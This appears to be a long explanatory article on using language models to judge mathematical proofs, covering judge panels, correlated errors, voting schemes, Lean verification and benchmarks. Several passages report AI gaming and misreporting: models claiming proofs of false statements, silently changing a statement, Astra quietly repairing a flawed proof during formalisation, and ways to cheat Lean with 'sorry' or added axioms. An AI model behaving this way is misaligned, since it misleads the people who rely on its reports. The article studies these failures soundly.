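A judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In the olympiad test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 88.3% of the 350 proofs, but it also located any error correctly on only 72.3%. In the 56 proofs that make up the difference, it rightly rejected the proof but blamed a different step from the one the experts had marked. A student relying on that feedback would fix the wrong line, though a leaderboard based on verdicts would be unaffected.

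As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models as judges of mathematical proofs. The closest is a test by Yeadon and colleagues, in which Fable 5 was the best judge of physics solutions. The newest models have been tested as provers, and in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without an error. They are probably better judges than the models in QEDBench, because a model that can solve a problem usually judges solutions to it better, but nobody has measured how much better they are.

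Astra's proofs also differed more from Euclid's than the older Claude Opus 4.6's proofs did. If that holds for other problems, judges will grade more valid proofs that look nothing like the reference solution, and a judge that marks by resemblance will fail more of them.

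## Combining several verdicts and calling in people

A second judge helps only where it makes different mistakes from the first. If three judges each accept one flawed proof in five and their errors are unrelated, all three will accept only one flawed proof in 125. If they always err together, the panel is no better than a single judge. Real panels fall in between, and proof judges share enough errors that people still need to check some of the proofs every judge accepts.

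### Three cheap judges against two expensive ones

IMO-GradingBench, which Google DeepMind researchers released with *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, has 1,000 candidate proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems, each with an expert mark from 0 to 7. Benjamin Grayzel used it in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* to test whether cheap open-weight models could replace frontier models as judges. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and the candidate proof, but not the problem's marking scheme. It gave a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a mark of 6 or more was a pass.

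Grayzel picked three cheap judges on a first sample of 200 proofs, partly because their biases offset each other. Gemma-4-31B scored proofs about 0.5 marks too high, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them about 0.8 marks too low, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. The table compares them with two frontier models on a separate sample of 200.

| Judge | Pass agreement | Cohen's kappa | Cost per 1,000 proofs |
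|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | $1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | $3.50 |
| Majority of the three cheap judges | 85.5% | 0.673 | $8.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | $162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | 0.655 | $35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | $3.55 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

(The costs are May 2026 prices, scaled up from 200 proofs.)

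The sample of 200 proofs is too small to rank the top five rows reliably, but it is large enough to show that GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and the majority vote are at most about five points worse than either frontier model. Giving Gemini more reasoning cost four times as much and changed ten verdicts, but the changes cancelled out. The majority vote cost five times as much as GPT-OSS alone and did no better.

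GPT-OSS's first place was partly luck. When Grayzel repeated the test three times, GPT-OSS scored 86.3%, 82.9% and 83.5%, while DeepSeek's four runs ranged from 86.0% to 90.5%. On all 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek led 87.3% to 84.2%. Some of the variation may come from hosting, since the service sent DeepSeek's calls to ten different providers. Passing a proof only if all three judges passed it gave the steadiest scores, between 89.5% and 91.5%.

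### How the votes fell on 1,000 proofs

The human markers passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs. Grayzel reports precision and recall for each judge and each rule, so we can calculate how many valid and how many flawed proofs each one passed.

| Judges that passed the proof | Valid proofs | Flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 265 | 45 |
| Two | 46 | 62 |
| One | 18 | 107 |
| None | 12 | 445 |
| Total | 341 | 659 |

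A majority vote accepts the 418 proofs in the top two rows, 107 of which are flawed, and rejects 30 valid ones. Unanimity accepts only the 310 proofs in the top row, 45 of which are flawed, and rejects 76 valid ones. The two rules differ on the 108 proofs that exactly two judges passed, and slightly more than half of those are flawed. Overall agreement is similar for the two rules (86.3% for the majority and 87.9% for unanimity) because unanimity accepts fewer flawed proofs but rejects more valid ones.

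Before marking the 600 proofs that had not been used to choose the judges or rules, Grayzel recorded a prediction that unanimity would win. Unanimity tied with the majority vote at 87.3%, again with higher precision (86.1% against 77.6%) and lower recall. The trade-off was less favorable on the 435 proofs in ProofBench, where unanimity passed 7 flawed proofs instead of 21 but missed 39 of the 94 valid ones instead of 17.

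The ranking of the judges by kappa also reversed on ProofBench, with Gemma going from worst to best and DeepSeek from best to worst. So the direction of the trade-off seems to carry over to new proofs, but the best judge and rule don't.

A strict rule can also include a judge that has almost no effect on the result. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS both passed 311 of the 1,000 proofs, and Gemma rejected only one of those. Dropping Gemma would have cut the cost by about two fifths and left the result almost unchanged. Gemma's leniency made it useful for offsetting stricter judges in a majority vote but nearly useless as a veto.

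### Errors the judges share

DeepSeek passed 9.6% of the flawed proofs, GPT-OSS 18.2% and Gemma 27.8%. If their errors had been independent, the number of flawed proofs that all three passed would have been about

659 × 0.096 × 0.182 × 0.278 ≈ 3.

The actual number was 45. Independence also predicts that all three would reject fewer than one valid proof, and they rejected 12.

Part of this comes from the marking scale, because people had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or 5, marks that the judges could not give. The other 13 shared false passes are still four times the number predicted for the whole set. Some of them may have occurred because the errors were hard for any reader to find, rather than because the models share a quirk. Either way, a fourth judge of the same kind would probably pass many of these proofs too.

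A standard formula shows how much a panel loses. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine LLM judges on a language task outside mathematics. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. For Grayzel's three judges, the published results for each pair imply an average correlation of about 0.43, so the panel was worth about 1.6 judges.

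The formula also implies that, at a correlation of 0.43, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3, independent judges. Adding a judge that is less correlated with the others would help more than adding several of the same kind, even if that judge were somewhat less accurate.

Shared errors also make agreement between judges a poor substitute for agreement with experts. Ospanov and colleagues compared 14 judges on Trojan-Bench's proofs with planted errors. When the judges had a reference solution and marking scheme, their marks had an average correlation of 0.64 with each other and 0.50 with the experts' marks. Someone who validated a new judge against an existing one would therefore overestimate how well it agrees with experts.

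### Asking the same judge again

Running a judge several times and taking a vote removes mistakes that it makes only occasionally, but mistakes that it makes nearly every time become even more likely. Suppose a judge runs 12 times and a proof needs at least 8 passes to be accepted. A flawed proof that passes a single run 30% of the time will pass the vote about 1% of the time, while one that passes a single run 90% of the time will pass the vote 99.6% of the time.

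Cheap judges make enough occasional mistakes that running them several times is worth trying. When Grayzel required GPT-OSS to pass a proof in all three runs, its agreement with the human verdicts rose from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%, and Gemma's rose from 81.0% to 84.9%. DeepSeek's gain was smaller, from 88.1% to 89.5%. GPT-OSS and Gemma were both lenient, so they benefited more from a rule that could only make them stricter.

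Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, measured this inconsistency on a harder version of the task, with no reference solution or marking scheme. They tested four smaller open-weight models against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set, ProofArena. On the two sets with marks, only proofs marked 7 counted as correct.

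The smaller models were up to about 10 points behind in balanced accuracy, which gives valid and flawed proofs equal weight. Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort scored 87.7%. The gap in consistency was larger, with the smaller models up to 25 points less likely to return the same verdict three times in a row.

Nearly all of the accuracy gap came from accepting flawed proofs. The smaller models' false-pass rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the false-fail rates of the two groups differed by only 1.1 points. According to Naik and colleagues, the judge sometimes repeated a flawed proof's bad reasoning and endorsed it, and at other times supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof as if the argument had been there.

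Grayzel's cheap judges matched the frontier models, perhaps because a reference solution supplies some of the reasoning that a weaker judge can't do alone. But the two studies also used different models, pass marks and measures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

### Asking different questions

To find prompts that would expose the missed errors, Naik and colleagues had GPT-5 mini use the reference solutions to describe what was wrong with 140 flawed proofs. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, then repeatedly rewrote prompts for GPT-OSS-120B until the model found each error with at least one of them. An error counted as found only if GPT-OSS-120B judged the proof incorrect and gave a reason that matched GPT-5 mini's description.

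The search ended with 12 prompts. Together they found 137 of the 140 errors, while the strictest prompt alone found only 108. With one prompt, the judge tries to disprove each lemma with small examples. With another, it looks for conclusions that don't follow from their premises. With the cleverest, it repairs the proof and rejects it if the repair requires real changes, so its habit of filling in missing arguments helps it find the gaps.

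Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt finds fault would fail too many valid ones, since some prompts alone wrongly rejected more than a third of the correct proofs. A second search for a combination that accepts valid proofs and rejects flawed ones produced a vote of 12 calls. One general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each. A proof passes if at least 8 calls accept it, so the general prompt can't pass a proof without support from at least three of the others.

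The vote made every smaller model more accurate and more consistent. Qwen3.5-35B showed the clearest gain. On ProofBench, its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, ahead of both frontier models, and the share of proofs that got the same verdict in all three runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The prompts had been tuned using only GPT-OSS-120B, on proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so a gain for another model on another set is good evidence that the prompts catch general weaknesses.

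Two comparisons suggest that the variety of the prompts mattered more than the number of calls. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse on both measures, even though the researchers chose the passing threshold afterwards to favour it. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt, so a judge apparently doesn't check a dozen things carefully when one prompt lists them all.

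The frontier models still have an advantage when it is important to avoid passing flawed proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the full vote still passed 14% of the flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort passed 5% in a single call. The vote may not save much money either. At Grayzel's prices, 12 GPT-OSS calls would cost about 2 cents per proof, compared with 3.5 cents for one Gemini 3.1 Pro call.

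### MABGrader argues for every mark

Averaging or voting on marks works only if the judge gives the right mark often enough. In one Trojan-Bench case, Kimi K2.5 gave a worthless proof a 7 in all 16 attempts, so voting could not correct the mark. Ospanov and colleagues designed MABGrader to make the judge consider marks that it would not have proposed.

The judge first writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a referee. In each round it reads one mark and its justification and rates how fair the mark is on a scale from 1 to 5. The program converts this rating to a number between 0 and 1. Once the referee has rated each mark once, the program has to decide which marks it should rate again.

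This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. In round t, MABGrader picks the mark with the highest value of

average rating so far + c √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the referee has already rated that mark. The first term favours marks that have done well. The second favours marks that have had few ratings, and the constant c sets how much that counts.

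Suppose that in round 11 the mark 6 has three ratings averaging 0.75, and the mark 1 has a single rating of 0.5. With c = 0.25, the formula gives 1.07 for the mark 6 and 1.05 for the mark 1, so the referee rates the mark 6 again. With c = 1, the values are 2.01 and 2.69, so the referee rates the mark 1 again instead. Ospanov and colleagues used c = 0.25 and 16 rounds.

The table compares MABGrader with the most common of 16 marks under the ProofGrader prompt, on the 48 Trojan-Bench solutions. Bias is in marks.

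| Judge | Weighted kappa, vote | Weighted kappa, MABGrader | Bias, vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

Ospanov and colleagues summarise this as a 26.4% improvement in kappa, the average of the four judges' relative gains. The strongest judge gained nothing. The other three had been far too generous, and having to consider low marks seems to have corrected that. Kimi's average bias almost disappeared, but the spread of its errors around that average grew from about 1.8 marks to 2.6, so it marked some proofs much too low.

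The researchers also chose c = 0.25 after trying five values on these same 48 solutions with DeepSeek. The choice probably had little effect, because DeepSeek's kappa stayed between 0.61 and 0.66 for all five values. On solutions with errors planted by a machine, MABGrader beat voting for all three judges tested, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The method needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme, since the justifications and ratings refer to them. It also takes about 24 calls per proof, eight for the justifications and 16 for the ratings. An ordinary vote gives the same agreement with fewer calls if the judge is already well calibrated. If the judge is lenient, it is simpler to switch to a better one.

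### The jury at the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The MathArena team had three frontier models mark AI solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The jury, described in *Beyond Benchmarks*, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. All three could run code to check calculations. If their marks were close, the solution received the lowest of the three. If not, each judge saw all three assessments and marked again, and the solution received the lowest of the revised marks. (A bug made the system treat marks two points apart as close. The team recommends a limit of one.)

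Taking the lowest mark is like requiring a unanimous verdict, since the lowest mark reaches 6 only if every judge gives at least 6. The team chose this rule because LLM judges tend to be too generous.

People who could see the judges' explanations then reviewed every solution. The table covers solutions by the three models on the jury. It gives the final human mark as a percentage of full marks, then how many percentage points the jury's mark and each judge's mark were above or below it.

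| Solver | Human mark | Jury | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | −0.6 | +11.3 | +6.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | −0.6 | +19.1 | +11.9 | 0 |

Gemini gave its own solutions 11.3 points too many and Claude's 19.1 too many. Claude gave its own solutions 11.9 points too many and Gemini's 6.0 too many. These figures are a poor test of favouritism because solutions with more faults leave more room for overmarking. A fairer comparison is the share of deserved deductions that each judge failed to make.

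Most of the overmarking was general leniency rather than favouritism by judges towards their own solutions. Claude missed 22% of the deductions on its own solutions and 23% on Gemini's, so it showed no sign of favouring itself. Gemini missed 44% on its own and 36% on Claude's, which is compatible with mild favouritism, but six problems are too few to establish it. QEDBench's estimates of favouritism towards a judge's own model family were also small.

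The jury's totals and GPT-5.4's were both almost identical to the human ones. The other two judges made little difference on these solutions, since the jury's total was only 0.6 points below GPT-5.4's for each of the three solvers. The jury was still a reasonable choice, because nobody knew in advance which judge would be the reliable one.

The agreement with people is also less independent than it looks, because the reviewers had read the judges' explanations. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every fault, and concentrated on whether similar faults received similar marks. An error that all three judges missed on these problems would have gone uncorrected in the final human marks. Grayzel's results suggest that such errors are not rare, at least with weaker judges.

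### Choosing a rule and deciding what people read

The usual advice is to have people check the proofs on which judges disagree. Whether that is the best use of their time depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong proof or to reject a correct one. The following procedure assumes a trial set of proofs that experts have already marked.

1. Decide how many false fails are as bad as one false pass, and call this number r. It might be 10 or more for a claimed solution to an open problem, and well below 1 for a student's exam.

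2. Run every candidate judge on the trial proofs and make a table like the one above, with the number of valid and flawed proofs for each number of passes. Look at which judges' votes ever change the outcome, and drop any that don't.

3. For each rule, multiply the false passes by r and add the false fails. The lowest total wins. On IMO-GradingBench the majority vote scores 107r + 30 and unanimity scores 45r + 76, so unanimity is better once r exceeds about 0.74. On ProofBench the totals are 21r + 17 and 7r + 39, and unanimity is better only above about 1.6. If both errors are equally bad, the two sets recommend opposite rules, which is why the table has to come from proofs like those the judges will mark. It makes sense to include the best single judge, alone and repeated, since a panel may not beat it.

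4. Work out what a person would gain by reading one more proof from each row. Suppose the marker uses unanimity. Of the proofs with two passes, 43% are valid, so each reading saves 0.43 false fails on average. Of the proofs with three passes, 14.5% are flawed, so each reading saves 0.145 false passes, worth 0.145r. The second figure is larger once r exceeds about 3. For an exam, then, people should start with the split votes. For a training reward or a research claim, they should start with the proofs that every judge accepted.

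These figures assume that the human reader is always right, which is optimistic for borderline proofs. A stronger model is a doubtful replacement for the reader. GPT-5.5 re-marked a sample of the disputed proofs that included 25 of the unanimous false passes, and it passed 10 of those too. Its decisions often depended on questions that the marking scheme should settle, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

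5. Give the reader of a split vote the judges' specific objections. Checking whether a named lemma is false usually takes less time than reading the whole proof with no idea where to look. The reader should still decide whether the objection matters to the conclusion.

6. Check a random sample of the proofs that all the judges passed, even if r is small, because disagreement will never reveal an error that they share. Here the reader should not see the verdicts first. A sample of 60 from the 310 unanimous passes would contain about nine flawed proofs, enough to put the share of flawed proofs between roughly 8% and 26%. The share will be higher on harder problems, where fewer of the proofs are valid.

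7. Keep sampling after the judges have earned some trust. Idrissi points out that a system may perform differently after an update, or on a new subject, and that nobody would notice if the checking had stopped. When the share of flawed proofs in the sample rises, the table from the trial no longer describes the judges, and the choice of rule needs to be made again.

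## Proofs that have no reference solution

ProofBench, IMO-GradingBench and the other test sets used problems that somebody had already solved. New mathematics often has no reference solution, and even on olympiad problems the strongest judges were less accurate when they graded without one. Three methods replace this kind of grading with an easier decision. A solver can write the proof in Lean so that a program can check it. A tester can ask for a proof of a false claim, because any proof offered must be wrong. A model can also search a paper for a specific error, which a person then confirms. Otherwise experts have to read the proofs, as they did for the First Proof project in June 2026.

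### How Lean turns proof checking into calculation

The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A proof term is a complete record of an argument, including the rule or earlier theorem that justifies each step. The kernel is a program with a short, fixed list of rules, and it checks whether every step follows them in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the term.

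In Lean, the claim that a² + b² is at least 2 when a + b = 2 looks like this:

`theorem sum_sq (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : 2 ≤ a^2 + b^2`

In the part before the last colon, a and b are real numbers and h is the assumption a + b = 2. The rest is the conclusion. The proof that uses (a − b)² passes, because it needs only algebra and the fact that squares aren't negative. The symmetry solution fails, because no rule leads from symmetry to a = b.

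A solver can easily cheat in Lean by using the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or by declaring the desired theorem as a new axiom. The tool Comparator blocks both. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that states the theorem without a proof, and the solver submits a separate file. According to Lean's page on Comparator, a submission that passes proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. This guarantee assumes that the kernel has no bugs, but an option adds a second, independent kernel, and then only one of the two has to be correct.

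### Checking what the statement means

This process cannot check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, the file's contents must be "trusted or manually validated to have the intended meaning".

Small slips can change a statement's meaning a lot. If the statement above had ℕ, the natural numbers, in place of ℝ, it would cover only the pairs (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and a solver could prove it by checking three cases. If it had the extra assumption ab = 2, no real numbers would satisfy its assumptions, since (a − b)² would have to be 4 − 8 = −4. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof that a² + b² is at least 1,000. Even the correct version is only a claim that 2 is a lower bound. To be a claim that 2 is the minimum, it must also include the condition that some pair reaches 2.

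Bill Gasarch, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, considers this a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. Checking for it is much less work than refereeing, though, because the reader has to understand the statement and the definitions it uses but can ignore the proof.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how such a check can work. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis says that there is a constant c > 0 for which every algorithm needs time 2ᶜⁿ. OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has a smaller exponent, and the paper came with a Lean proof.

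The paper and the Lean proof don't give the same exponent. As Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains, the two exponents are of the order of

n · log log n / √(log n) in the paper, and

n · (log log n)² / √(log n) in Lean.

Both grow more slowly than cn for every positive c, so either refutes the hypothesis. (When log n is 2²⁰, they are about 0.02n and 0.39n, ignoring constant factors.) The Lean proof therefore certifies the refutation but not the paper's sharper running time.

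Stefan Szeider read the Lean statement the day after the announcement and concluded in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm achieving the paper's bound is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem doesn't mention this limit, which doesn't affect the refutation but means that the algorithm isn't useful in practice, even though the result was proved in Lean.

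Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) treats the exponential time hypothesis as false, although Fortnow had not checked the proof himself. Other researchers had already posted simpler proofs by then. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study the argument. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, had introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

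### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but the written proof published with it can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. The proof's claim that both factors are non-negative is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative for x < 1.

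They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The compiled file helps someone who wants to know whether the claim is true, but misleads anyone who takes it as evidence that the original argument was sound. A model asked to translate the symmetry solution could also add the missing square without flagging the change.

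The same mismatch occurs in research. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and released a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the Lean code with the paper. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 because the two proofs sum different series. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

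Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and don't say that the paper's lemmas are wrong, but they argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review if people are going to rely on its intermediate results. This seems right, because a mathematician who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is citing something that Lean has not checked.

They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a specialist from comparing a particular lemma with its Lean version.

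### ArXivLean

ArXivLean, part of the MathArena platform, tests whether models can write Lean proofs of new research results. For the September 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra turned concise results from recent papers into Lean statements, and a MathArena team member experienced in Lean checked that each matched its source. That left 53 problems. Models receive each problem in words and in Lean, and Comparator checks their proofs, so nobody has to grade them.

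The scores in *Beyond Benchmarks* work out to 25 problems for Claude Opus 5.5, 21 for Gemini 4 Argon, 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The differences between the top three are small for a test of this size.

These proofs should contain essentially no false passes, provided that the statements are right, but there may well be false fails. A model that fails on ArXivLean may have had a good argument that it couldn't formalise. Sol wrote valid Lean proofs for 35.8% of the ArXivLean problems, and in the same month it got 91.5% of MathArena's final-answer questions right. The questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much is lost in formalisation. False fails are also a concern for the 68-problem benchmark introduced in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which describes formalising a breakthrough as essentially a separate project from making one. The benchmark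 allows each AI system $300 per problem.

The choice of problems also makes the scores higher than they would be on research in general. The reviewer kept only statements whose proofs could reasonably be written in Lean, because models otherwise score close to zero.

Much of the extra work is in steps that paper proofs omit. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow takes a well-known proof about randomised algorithms that comes down to a single formula. Claude could formalise the main probabilistic argument without much trouble, but the argument uses the inequality nᵏ/2ⁿ < 1, which fails for some small n (when k = 2, it fails at n = 2, 3 and 4), so short inputs need separate treatment. Lean also requires a proof that a computer can evaluate the formula in reasonable time. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention, since the formula only combines a few basic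 operations, but he calls it very complicated to formalise.

*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) calls this overhead the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Fortnow suspects it is very large in complexity theory.

Barkallah and colleagues estimate that formalising a research result can take months or years of expert effort, even with AI assistance. That estimate may already be out of date for the leading labs. Fortnow's first draft of *Complexity and Lean* used L = RL = BPL, a result about computers with very little memory, as an example of something nobody had formalised. OpenAI released a Lean proof of it before the post was published.

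### BrokenArXiv

BrokenArXiv avoids the difficulty of judging proofs by asking models to prove false claims. Any proof of such a claim must contain an error, so the judge only has to classify the model's response, without finding the error. This is closer in difficulty to comparing two final answers than to grading a proof.

Since August 2026 the false claims have come from papers that refute them, for example by disproving a conjecture. One question asks for a proof that there is a non-commutative group of odd order in which exactly 1/17 of the pairs of elements commute. A model extracts each claim, another pass derives a refutation from the source paper, and then a person reviews the result.

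The scale runs from 0 to 3. To illustrate it, suppose the false claim is "if 8 divides n², then 8 divides n".

| Points | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims to have proved the statement | Gives a faulty proof that 8 divides n |
| 1 | Changes the statement without saying so | Proves that 4 divides n and presents this as the requested result |
| 2 | Admits that it changed the statement, or that it has no complete proof | Says that it could prove only that 4 divides n |
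| 3 | Says that the statement is false | Points out that 8 divides 4² but not 4 |

A model can't earn 2 points for an admitted change to the claim if the new claim still contradicts what the source paper proved. In the example, a response that added the condition n > 4 would get at most 1 point, because n = 12 is another counterexample.

The MathArena team tested the judge against a human annotator on 100 random responses, and the two agreed on 95. The team rechecked the other five and found that the annotator was wrong in three, so the judge was wrong in at most two of them. Three other LLM judges agreed with the original judge on at least 96.9% of responses.

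With a sample of only 100, two errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The review covered only disagreements between the judge and the annotator, so it would have missed any response that both misread. Still, agreement was much better than any judge of olympiad proofs achieved, and an error on this scale is often only a single point.

The scores show that solving problems and recognising false claims are fairly separate abilities. These are the percentages from the September editions.

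| Model | Final answers | False claims | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5 | 82.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1 | 76.7 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7 | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2 | 63.5 | 17.0 |

A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would get 2 out of 3 points every time, or 66.7%. Gemini 4 Argon scored well below that, although it did better than Opus on final answers. A model that scores 3, 3 and 0 has the same average as one that scores 2, 2 and 2, but only the first has produced a false proof. The share of zeros is worth reporting separately, because false proofs matter to anyone who has to read the output.

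GPT-6 Astra had no zeros on the August edition. In 168 responses, it called the statement false 77 times and said it couldn't prove it 91 times. This is impressive, given that models regularly claimed to have proved false statements when the benchmark first appeared in March. It doesn't show that the risk of such claims is zero, since the responses include repeated attempts at the same questions and all concern one kind of claim.

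More importantly, BrokenArXiv tests a model's behaviour and can't certify any particular proof. It contains no true statements, so it can't detect a bad argument for a true one. The symmetry solution is such an argument, because the minimum of a² + b² is 2. A model could reject every false claim in BrokenArXiv and still leave gaps in its proofs of true theorems.

### Searching papers for errors

Gehrunger's figures for errors in arXiv papers come from a MathArena study that used GPT-6.1 Sol. The model extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples, which were then verified and sorted by severity. The earlier papers date from January 2025 to July 2026 and the later ones from August and September 2026. The numbers of papers in the table are calculated from the percentages in Gehrunger's post on Proofs and Prompts.

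| Worst problem found | 656 earlier papers | 137 later papers |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% (234) | 60.58% (83) |
| Literally false, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% (183) | 21.9% (30) |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.95% (39) | 1.46% (2) |

The fall in major errors depends on only two later papers. If the true rate were still about 5%, a sample of 137 papers would contain two or fewer with major errors a few percent of the time. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much stronger evidence of a change because it is far too large to be luck.

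Besides the AI checks that authors now run before posting, another possible explanation Gehrunger offers is that more recent papers are partly written by AI and a model has more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. The papers have improved if the checks are the cause, but if AI writing is the cause, they may contain as many errors as before and the model finds fewer of them. The study measures only the share of papers in which a model finds an error, which is the share that contain one multiplied by the chance of finding it.

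The method also can't find a bad proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol checked a paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote in 2023 and reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain functions, though the theorem still seemed to hold. The co-author had noticed the same fault a few months earlier.

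That was one of a few dozen published papers that Castillo-Ramirez checked with AI. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Some were stated theorems that had counterexamples.

If a model reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, Castillo-Ramirez can check the report in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A false alarm therefore wastes little time, and a judge can be useful for finding errors even if nobody would trust it to certify a proof as correct.

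### Errors that the search missed

All five of the AI's reports were confirmed, which is some evidence of its precision, but with so few cases the true figure could still be as low as about one half. The reports provide almost no evidence about how many errors the AI missed. If Castillo-Ramirez had checked 40 papers, the same five reports could have come from an AI that missed no errors or from one that missed many.

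| Papers that contain an error | Share the AI caught | Share of the 35 unflagged papers that contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 14% |
| 20 | 25% | 43% |

We can't distinguish between the rows by confirming the reports, because all the evidence needed is in the 35 papers that nobody reread. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that the number of missed mistakes is unknown.

The MathArena figures suggest that the top row is unlikely. About 36% of the earlier arXiv papers had an error that needed at least a simple repair. At that rate, 40 papers would include about 15 with errors, and the AI would have caught a third of them. This estimate is rough because published papers in a few chosen areas may be more reliable than arXiv preprints.

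Measuring how many errors a judge misses requires papers with known errors. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 arXiv papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Their block method found considerably more of the known errors in these papers than an ordinary LLM judge, although the two had found about the same share in competition proofs. Checking one block at a time is probably more useful for research papers because they are longer.

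This test has the opposite weakness from Castillo-Ramirez's. If the model reports an error that isn't on the list, the report may be a false alarm, or the error may be real but never disclosed by the authors. Errors that authors found and corrected may also be easier to detect than those still in the literature, so the share caught could overstate how well the model detects errors in general.

### How experts graded First Proof

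Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe what it takes to have people read AI proofs of research problems. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems attempted them without human help and produced 39 solutions. (One system returned nothing for Problem 6 because of a technical fault.)

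The contributors had solutions, but these were of limited use for marking. AI systems found different arguments from the human ones on Problems 3, 5 and 9, and the new approach in one solution to Problem 5 impressed the referees.

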